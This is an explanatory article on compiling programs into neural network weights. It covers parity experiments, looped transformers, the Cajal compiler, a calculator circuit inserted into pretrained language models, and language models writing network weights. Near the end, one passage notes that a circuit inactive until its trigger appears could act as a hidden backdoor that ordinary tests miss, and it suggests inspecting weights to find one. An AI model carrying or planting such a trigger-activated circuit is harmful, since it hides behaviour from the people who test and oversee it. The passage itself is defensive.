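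The objective ranks the correct solution, the sequential program compiled by ALTA, far ahead of the solution that training found from random weights. The compiled program's description is about 3,200 times shorter.

The random start failed badly even on the objective itself. Alice could send the 100,000 labels without a model, using one bit for each, so the trained model is 28 times as long as a plain list of the answers. Switching to plain stochastic gradient descent gave a slightly shorter total of about 2.6 million bits, but that model scored 49.6% on the longer inputs and hadn't learned even the training examples. The compiled start shows that a good solution exists and would score well on the objective, but not that training can find one.

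To look for the cause, Shaw and colleagues trained a small MLP to copy four bits. Training from random weights reached a total of 337 bits at best, compared with 99 bits for weights set by hand. The learned prior had collapsed into a single broad peak, while the handmade solution had several narrow ones. With a single peak, moving weights towards a few exact values gains little. They think this collapse may be one cause and suggest optimisation methods that discourage it.

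### Loops that do learn to generalise

All the ordinary parity models in the ALTA experiments applied the same number of layers to every input. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) made the number of passes depend on the input's length instead. An input of $n$ bits goes through the same block $n$ times, and the training loss depends only on the final answer. An 11-bit input trains the block to finish after 11 passes, and a 12-bit input after 12. A block that does one step per pass fits all these cases. The model receives the original input again before each pass and has no position encodings.

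After training on up to 20 bits, these models computed parity almost perfectly on more than 40. So training on final answers without traces can find a solution that works on inputs much longer than those in training. But the training data also include the number of steps each input requires, which Fan and colleagues acknowledge someone has to know in advance. This is much less information than a full trace, though it may be enough to rule out counting in a single pass as the easiest solution. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) uses the same schedule and proposes training with a single pass first, then switching to loops.

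The learned loops become unreliable on much longer inputs. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained three parity models on this schedule, but without feeding the input back in at each pass. On inputs of 101 to 500 bits, the models scored 35%, 44% and 45%. One reason is that the pass that gives the right answer drifts away from pass $n$ by about 0.6 to 1.3 passes for every 100 bits. Adding a trained linear layer between passes raised one model's score from 45% to 74% on these lengths but lowered it from 48% to 36% on inputs of 505 to 1,000 bits. The compiled program does not drift, because a variable records when each position is done.

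Sharing weights doesn't force a model to repeat the same step either. Wu and colleagues trained looped models to follow eight links through a graph in eight passes, again checking only the final answer. On some inputs the model advanced mostly one link per pass, and on others mostly two. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) likewise concludes that the training conditions, rather than the loop, determine what kind of computation emerges. It classifies computations by whether the number of passes needed stays constant or grows logarithmically or linearly with the input, as in the counting, tree and sequential methods for parity, respectively.

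Supervising every pass makes the steps regular, as expected from trace supervision, but can also make a model less flexible. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro, a looped language model, to delete pairs of neighbouring antonyms from a list, with four passes and up to four deletions. They trained one version on the result of every pass and the other only on the final answer. They then froze both versions and trained a linear layer to help them make five to eight deletions in the same four passes. The version trained only on final answers reached 98.0%, while the version trained on every pass, which had learned to make exactly one deletion at a time, reached 7.8%.

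## Compiled parts inside learned networks

Training often fails to find programs that compiled weights can run, so it would be useful to compile the part of a task that someone can write down and train only the rest. Tracr and ALTA don't allow this because they compile closed programs, in which the programmer spells out every step. Tracr must list every value a variable can take, and ALTA's transition rules test for exact one-hot values, but learned networks rarely return exact values. If a program depends on whether a photograph shows a cat, a learned network might return 0.8 for yes and 0.2 for no, and neither compiler accounts for such an input. The compiled part must also let gradients through, because otherwise training on errors in the final answer can't improve the learned part.

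### A conditional that lets gradients through

Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *Compiling to linear neurons*, introduced Cajal, a small language for open programs. Their first example uses images of handwritten digits. If the image shows a 1, the network should return it unchanged, and otherwise it should return an image of a 1:

```
if one(image) then image else toOne(image)
```

The functions `one` and `toOne` have no code. Learned networks take their place.

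Cajal stores true as $(1, 0)$ and false as $(0, 1)$, so `one` returns two numbers, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. Most languages for building neural networks would compile a hard branch, which returns the image if $\alpha_1$ is 1 and the other result if it is not. A small change in $\alpha_1$ then almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero and `one` can't learn. Cajal computes both branches and mixes them:

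$$\alpha_1 \cdot \mathrm{image} + \alpha_2 \cdot \mathrm{toOne}(\mathrm{image}).$$

Suppose `one` returns 0.6 and 0.4, and a pixel is 0.9 in the original image and 0.2 in the converted one. The output is 0.62. If the image shows a 1, the correct value is 0.9, and the gradient pushes $\alpha_1$ up. The classifier therefore learns to recognise ones without labelled images.

A function from booleans to booleans compiles to a matrix whose columns are its results for true and false. For `if x then false else true`, with an input that is 80% true, this gives

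$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\ 0.2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.2\\ 0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

This works only if the program doesn't copy or discard variables, and Cajal's type system enforces that rule. The program `if x then x else false` breaks it by using `x` twice. It returns true and false unchanged, so its matrix would have to be the identity, which maps $(0.5, 0.5)$ to itself. But the mixing rule gives $0.5 \cdot (0.5, 0.5) + 0.5 \cdot (0, 1) = (0.25, 0.75)$. The first entry is the square of $\alpha_1$, which no matrix can produce.

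### The correctness theorem

Let $e$ be a program that returns a boolean, let $\sigma$ assign values to its free variables, and let $[\![\,\cdot\,]\!]$ stand for the compiled form. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues prove that

$$e \text{ evaluates to } v \text{ under } \sigma \iff [\![e]\!]\big([\![\sigma]\!]\big) = [\![v]\!].$$

The compiled network thus gives the program's answer, provided its inputs are exact encodings of values. Learned networks don't supply such exact inputs. In the paper's example, one might supply $(1.3, 4.7)$, which the matrix above would turn into $(4.7, 1.3)$. That output is well defined but isn't a truth value. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues argue that a practical notion of correctness would also have to predict whether the whole network learns its task. Nobody can predict this exactly for nonlinear networks, so the team turned to experiments.

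For the digit task, they built a network with three parallel paths. A classifier with 100 hidden units supplies $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, a fixed identity matrix passes the image through, and a network with 300 hidden units draws the 1. They compared it with an ordinary network of 400 hidden units on 60,000 training pairs, with 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size. In typical runs the ordinary network drew the same 1 whatever the input, while the compiled one also learned to return ones almost unchanged. (The paper gives both networks 627,200 trainable weights, but the stated layer sizes add up to only 549,000 for the compiled one.)

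The comparison favours the compiled network, because copying an image is the hard part of this task and the fixed path does it from the start. The ordinary network has to compress 784 pixels into 400 hidden units. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues think an ordinary network that solves the task probably exists.

Knowing the program also made one error easy to find. The trained network failed on a 1 that looked like a 2, and the classifier's output showed that the classifier had misclassified the image. When the researchers changed that output by hand, the network returned the right image. Adding a penalty for wrong classifications during training then fixed the problem.

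In their second task, a network had to decide whether two digits were both even or both odd. The compiled conditional combines the outputs of two learned classifiers. If the classifiers give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 for "even", it returns a probability of $0.9 \cdot 0.8 + 0.1 \cdot 0.2 = 0.74$ for "same". Networks with the compiled program learned fastest. A control with a random, trainable matrix in place of the program did slightly worse, but better than an ordinary network. Some of the gain therefore comes from dividing the task between two classifiers rather than from the program that joins them.

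### Loops, and compiled parts in transformers

Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling to Recurrent Neurons*, added loops. A number is again a one-hot vector, and the compiled loop mixes the results of all possible numbers of repetitions. If $B$ is the operation to repeat and $n_k$ is the weight on the number $k$, the result is

$$n_0\,x + n_1\,Bx + n_2\,B^2x + \dots$$

The test task was to blur an image of the digit $n$ vertically $n$ times. When the digit classifier assigns probability 0.7 to 2 and 0.3 to 3, the output is 70% of the image blurred twice plus 30% of the image blurred three times, so gradient descent can improve the classifier. The correctness theorem covers closed programs that return a boolean or a natural number. In theory the vector for a number has infinitely many entries, but the experiment used ten.

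The network with the compiled loop learned to blur different digits by different amounts, whereas an ordinary convolutional network blurred them all about equally. But a control that replaced the compiled map with a random matrix of the right shape learned about as well. That matrix has 6.1 million entries, going by its dimensions, so the control also had far more capacity. The compiled loop was less stable early in training because repetition magnifies the effect of a badly chosen operation. If $B$ doubles its input, for example, nine repetitions multiply it by 512. On a second task, which required blurring only odd digits, the compiled network scored best, helped by a branch that returns even digits unchanged. The experiments show that a network can learn with a compiled program inside it, but they give weaker evidence that the program's exactness is what helps.

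*Compiling to transformers*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, extends Cajal to transformers and proves the new compiler correct too. In the experiments, a program that reverses a sequence under a certain condition is compiled into an attention head, and gradient descent then trains the rest of the transformer. The transformers learned to use the program. Researchers can now test interpretability methods against a known program, as they did with Tracr, but in a network whose other weights come from training.

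### Obstacles in a pretrained model

In these experiments the researchers designed the network around the program. A pretrained language model comes with its own layers, which violate several of Tracr's assumptions. Sah addressed these problems while compiling a calculator into two pretrained models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B.

Both models apply RMSNorm, a form of layer normalisation that divides a vector by its root mean square. A stored 7 reaches the next layer as 3.5 if the root mean square is 2, and as 0.07 if it is 100. This divisor varies more than 250-fold between tokens and layers. The MLPs also have no biases. Tracr replaces biases with a dimension that always holds 1, but RMSNorm would rescale that dimension too.

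The MLPs are also gated. Each hidden unit applies $\mathrm{SiLU}(s) = s/(1+e^{-s})$, a smooth relative of the ReLU, to one weighted sum and multiplies the result by another. As the inputs shrink, the output falls towards zero at least as fast as their square. Sah proves that no single layer of this kind can test a threshold correctly at every scale.

The way out is to store a reference value $r$ beside each value $x$. Normalisation multiplies both by the same unknown factor $\lambda$, so their ratio doesn't change, and a row of hidden units with steadily growing weights can compute it:

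$$\frac{12\Delta}{\pi^2}\sum_k \mathrm{SiLU}(-a_k\lambda r)\,(-a_k\lambda x) \approx \frac{x}{r}, \qquad a_k = e^{k\Delta}.$$

At Sah's setting of $\Delta = 0.55$, each $a_k$ is 1.73 times the one before. If $\lambda$ is multiplied by 1.73, every unit produces what its neighbour produced before, and the total stays the same as long as the row is long enough. Covering a 250-fold range takes only about ten more units than covering a single scale. When Sah replaced the row with units of one scale, arithmetic accuracy fell from 96.7% to 8.3% in Granite and from 99.7% to 20.0% in Qwen.

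Rotary positions make it harder to look up a token at a fixed distance. The model rotates every query and key by angles that depend on position, so attention scores depend on how far apart two tokens are. Many of these angles change slowly with position, so if the circuit gives all the rotation frequencies positive weights, wrong distances score at least 0.61 when the right one scores 1. With some negative weights, every wrong distance up to 1,024 scores −0.355 or less. Positions without an operand score 0 and contain zeros, so they receive the attention when the wanted token is missing, much like the extra token in Tracr.

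Qwen3.5-4B needs a different solution because 24 of its 32 layers replace attention with a recurrent memory called Gated DeltaNet. Sah's circuit uses the short convolutions in these layers, which reach up to three tokens back, to move digits along, and leaves the eight attention layers alone.

### Making room for a calculator

The last obstacle is that every direction of the residual stream already carries some activity. Sah cleared the least active directions of Granite and put the circuit there. The circuit still got 97.5% of the sums right, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 14.3 to 1,743.

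Tracr-Injection, a 2025 method by Vergara-Browne and Soto, uses training to deal with this difficulty. Sah describes it as combining a projection that clears a subspace with distillation, which trains one network to reproduce another's behaviour. Training can repair some of the damage, and the model keeps its original width, but a trained copy of an algorithm lacks the guarantee that comes with calculated weights. Sah's failed projection included no repair, so it explains why Tracr-Injection needs training but doesn't test how well the method works.

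Sah instead widened the residual stream, from 2,560 dimensions to 3,700 in Granite and 5,115 in Qwen, and set all weights between the old and new dimensions to zero. The old and new dimensions still affect each other through normalisation. If the new dimensions in Granite hold only small numbers, they lower the mean square, and RMSNorm would make the old values about 20% too large. Multiplying RMSNorm's weights for the old dimensions by $\sqrt{2560/3700} \approx 0.83$ cancels this effect.

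The circuit responds to expressions such as "888 + 25 =", with two integers of up to six digits and a plus, minus or multiplication sign. For multiplication, the combined length of the numbers is also limited. For any other input, including expressions with decimals, dollar signs or longer chains of operations, a guard variable pushes the hidden units' gates so far below zero that floating-point arithmetic returns exactly 0. Neither this calculator circuit nor a similar one for Boolean formulas responded to any of 11,134 texts outside their domains.

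The circuit outputs its result by raising the score of the correct next token. It tracks how much of the number the model has written and stops changing the scores after the last digit. Qwen uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so a dimension that marks a digit in the question would also raise that digit's score in the answer. Sah stores the mark twice, with output weights of 255 and −255, so that the two copies' effects on the score cancel.

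Granite's accuracy depended on how the circuit's answer was split into tokens. Granite's tokens hold up to three digits, which allows 51 ways of splitting numbers of up to six digits. When an early version of the circuit wrote one digit per token, Granite solved only 37% of 60 school mathematics problems, down from 68%. The circuit's result was correct in 18 of the 19 problems that Granite newly failed, but Granite misread the unfamiliar digit sequences, for instance as decimals. Grouping the digits the way Granite normally does raised the score to 70%.

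### Exactness and cost

| | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero weights in the circuit | 1.33 million | 2.39 million |
| Sums with the correct whole number | 15.7% → 97.1% | 47.3% → 99.5% |
| Sums in mid-sentence | 26% → 98% | 42% → 100% |
| Memory | 6.8 → 7.9 GiB | 7.9 → 10.7 GiB |
| Time to read 2,048 tokens | 96 → 130 ms | 291 → 434 ms |
| Five tests of reasoning and reading | 56.5% → 56.9% | 66.1% → 66.4% |

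The calculator itself is more accurate than the second row suggests. In bfloat16, the low-precision format these models use, it produced the right digits for 99.2% of 1,200 sums in Granite and for all of them in Qwen. Granite sometimes added a decimal point and more digits after the circuit had finished. Counting those answers as wrong lowers its score to 90.8%.

Sah's proof that the circuit is exact holds only at higher precision. To find a carry in a multiplication, the circuit must keep its error below 0.5. The proven worst-case error is under 0.15 in single precision but 1.43 in bfloat16, so the proof does not cover the good results observed in bfloat16. Running only the circuit in single precision removed the remaining errors in Granite's digits.

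Fine-tuning on 12,800 examples reached 42% in Granite and 62% in Qwen. Fine-tuning is a weak baseline here, because the unmodified Qwen scored 74% in the same comparison.

The model kept its ordinary language ability. On the 4,392 questions in the table's last row, the changes were small and within limits that Sah had set before the test. However, when stored as ordinary full matrices, the widened Granite has 7.2 billion parameters instead of 3.7 billion, and nearly all of the new ones are zero. The memory and times in the table come from a version that skips the zeros. That version needs special software and still takes 36% to 55% longer to read a prompt, whether or not the prompt contains a sum.

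A circuit that adds exactly zero until its trigger appears could also serve as a back door. Ordinary tests would be unlikely to find it, so Sah recommends inspecting published weights for unexpected dimensions and for blocks with no connection to the rest of the model.

### A language model compiled into another

Qwenputer, the processor inside Qwen3.5-4B, can run any program that fits its memory, but slowly. Even with QwenPU's added unit for vector arithmetic, Qwen3.5-4B has to produce thousands of tokens for each character of output from stories260K, a story generator with 260,000 parameters. For LM², Chawla and Dhiman compiled the layers of a small network directly, without the processor.

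Their main difficulty was arithmetic. Bfloat16 can store every whole number up to 256 but not 257, so the sums inside an ordinary network would soon be inexact. They therefore trained a story generator whose hidden units output only 0 or 1. After the first layer, its weights are −1, 0 or 1, with at most 500 non-zero weights per unit. This keeps each unit's sum in a range narrow enough for a pair of ReLUs, like those in Loom's subtraction, to test exactly whether it reaches the unit's threshold. One MLP of the large model evaluates a whole hidden layer this way. The generator uses the last 16 characters and eight memory tables to choose the next character. The compiler places these tables in the recurrent state of Qwen's Gated DeltaNet layers. Each table records which character last followed a given short context. Once a story has mentioned Lily, a table for three-letter contexts can supply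 the "y" after "Lil".

The compiled generator occupies 40 layers placed before the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. It writes one character per token, and its output matched that of a separate integer version in every 300-character run tested. Qwen gave the same continuation as before these layers were added for 15 of 16 prompts.

The generator got worse, though. It needs 1.145 bits per character to encode new stories, compared with 0.894 for stories260K, although it has about 22 times as many weights. Chawla and Dhiman suspect that the restrictions on its arithmetic and its short window are the cause, but didn't test them separately. The combined model takes up 18.1 GB, whereas Qwen3.5-0.8B alone would need about 1.6 GB at two bytes per parameter. A separate program still has to prompt Qwen to classify whether a message calls for a story. This classification was correct for 56 of 60 messages,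 but a request for a haiku went to the story generator.

### Compiled circuit or external tool?

For most purposes, an external tool is the better choice today. In Sah's own comparison, a small Python program that detects sums and calculates the answers got all 1,200 right without changing any weights. It also adds almost no overhead when there is nothing to calculate.

Sah argues that the circuit is useful where running outside code is risky or forbidden, as in isolated or regulated systems. The calculation is stored in the weights, so the model never has to pause for another program. But a system can allow a calculator without allowing arbitrary code, so this argument is stronger for complicated tools than for arithmetic. Chawla and Dhiman make a similar case for keeping a specialist model inside a larger one, but they acknowledge that a separate small model could also run locally, would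 be easier to update and might need fewer resources. They didn't compare the two arrangements.

Saldyt and Kambhampati (2024) make a different argument in *Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries*. Training a language model to use a calculator normally requires examples of the right inputs to the calculator. If the tool is differentiable, the correct final answer may be enough, because gradients can pass through the tool and adjust what the model feeds into it. Saldyt and Kambhampati designed a version of the language model LLaMA 3 with a differentiable computer attached. A middle layer of LLaMA 3 supplies the inputs and selects a program from a compiled library, whose weights can stay frozen during training.

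Differentiability has its own drawbacks. If numbers are one-hot encoded, a table for multiplying numbers below 1,024 has more than a billion entries. Binary circuits are far smaller, but the gradient must pass through a long chain of gates. Saldyt and Kambhampati also say that gradients don't guarantee correct use, and they don't propose replacing ordinary tool calls entirely.

Whether a tool is inside or outside the model, the model must still choose it and give it the right inputs. Saldyt and Kambhampati point out that in a word problem, a calculator helps only with the intermediate sums, and the model still has to break the problem into steps. Consistent with this, Sah found that near-perfect arithmetic raised scores on 1,319 school mathematics problems by only about one percentage point, from 73.2% to 74.2% in Granite and from 75.6% to 76.4% in Qwen. The gain may have been small partly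 because the circuit does not handle dollar signs and decimals, which are common in such problems.

### Language models that write the weights

In weight-space programming, a language model replaces the compiler. GPT-6 Astra's Breakout network, which has only 815 non-zero weights, comes from the original experiments at MIT. It uses six of its 32 first-layer units, and these track the ball's direction and predict where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle there, and the network ignores the bricks.

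In their replication, Goworek and colleagues had Astra write new networks for the same game. These scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 for the original. To test whether Astra was repeating weights from its training data, they described two new versions of the game, one mirrored and one upside down. Astra's networks for those averaged 515, while a network for the standard game scored almost nothing on them. The MIT researchers had reported that a network of the same shape scored 25 after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning, but Goworek and colleagues consider that baseline weak. With better settings, the same training method has reached 679 elsewhere, though perhaps under different conditions.

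Every language model tested did better when it wrote the strategy as ordinary Python code than as network weights. On Breakout, Claude Opus 5's program scored 580, while its networks scored about 31. On Asterix, GPT-5.6 Sol's program scored 301, while its networks scored about 15. Astra's networks came closest to matching its programs, with half to two-thirds of their scores. Models wrote good strategies in code about one generation before they wrote them in weights, which suggests that the new ability is translating a strategy into weights rather than devising one.

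When no short program solves a task, a language model can still write down facts. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) asked three language models to build networks that answer multiple-choice science questions, giving them only ten sample questions. When the models were free to choose a design, none built a transformer. They wrote thousands of short factual sentences, turned each into a row of a sparse table, and added a fixed procedure for finding the best match. For example, the row encoding the fact that hollow bones make birds light decides the answer to a question about which adaptation helps a bird fly.

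The best of these tables, which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote, answered 54.4% of the questions correctly, against about 25% for guessing. When the same model wrote the weights of a small transformer instead, the score was 36.1%. Tables are easier to correct, because each wrong answer can be traced to a particular sentence, and deleting that sentence changes only about one other answer among 3,530. In a transformer the stored facts overlap and interfere, and the one Opus 5.5 wrote did worse than a plain keyword search through the same sentences. Pretraining still works much better than either method. The pretrained Qwen3.5-0.8B answered 82.1% correctly after fine-tuning on these questions.
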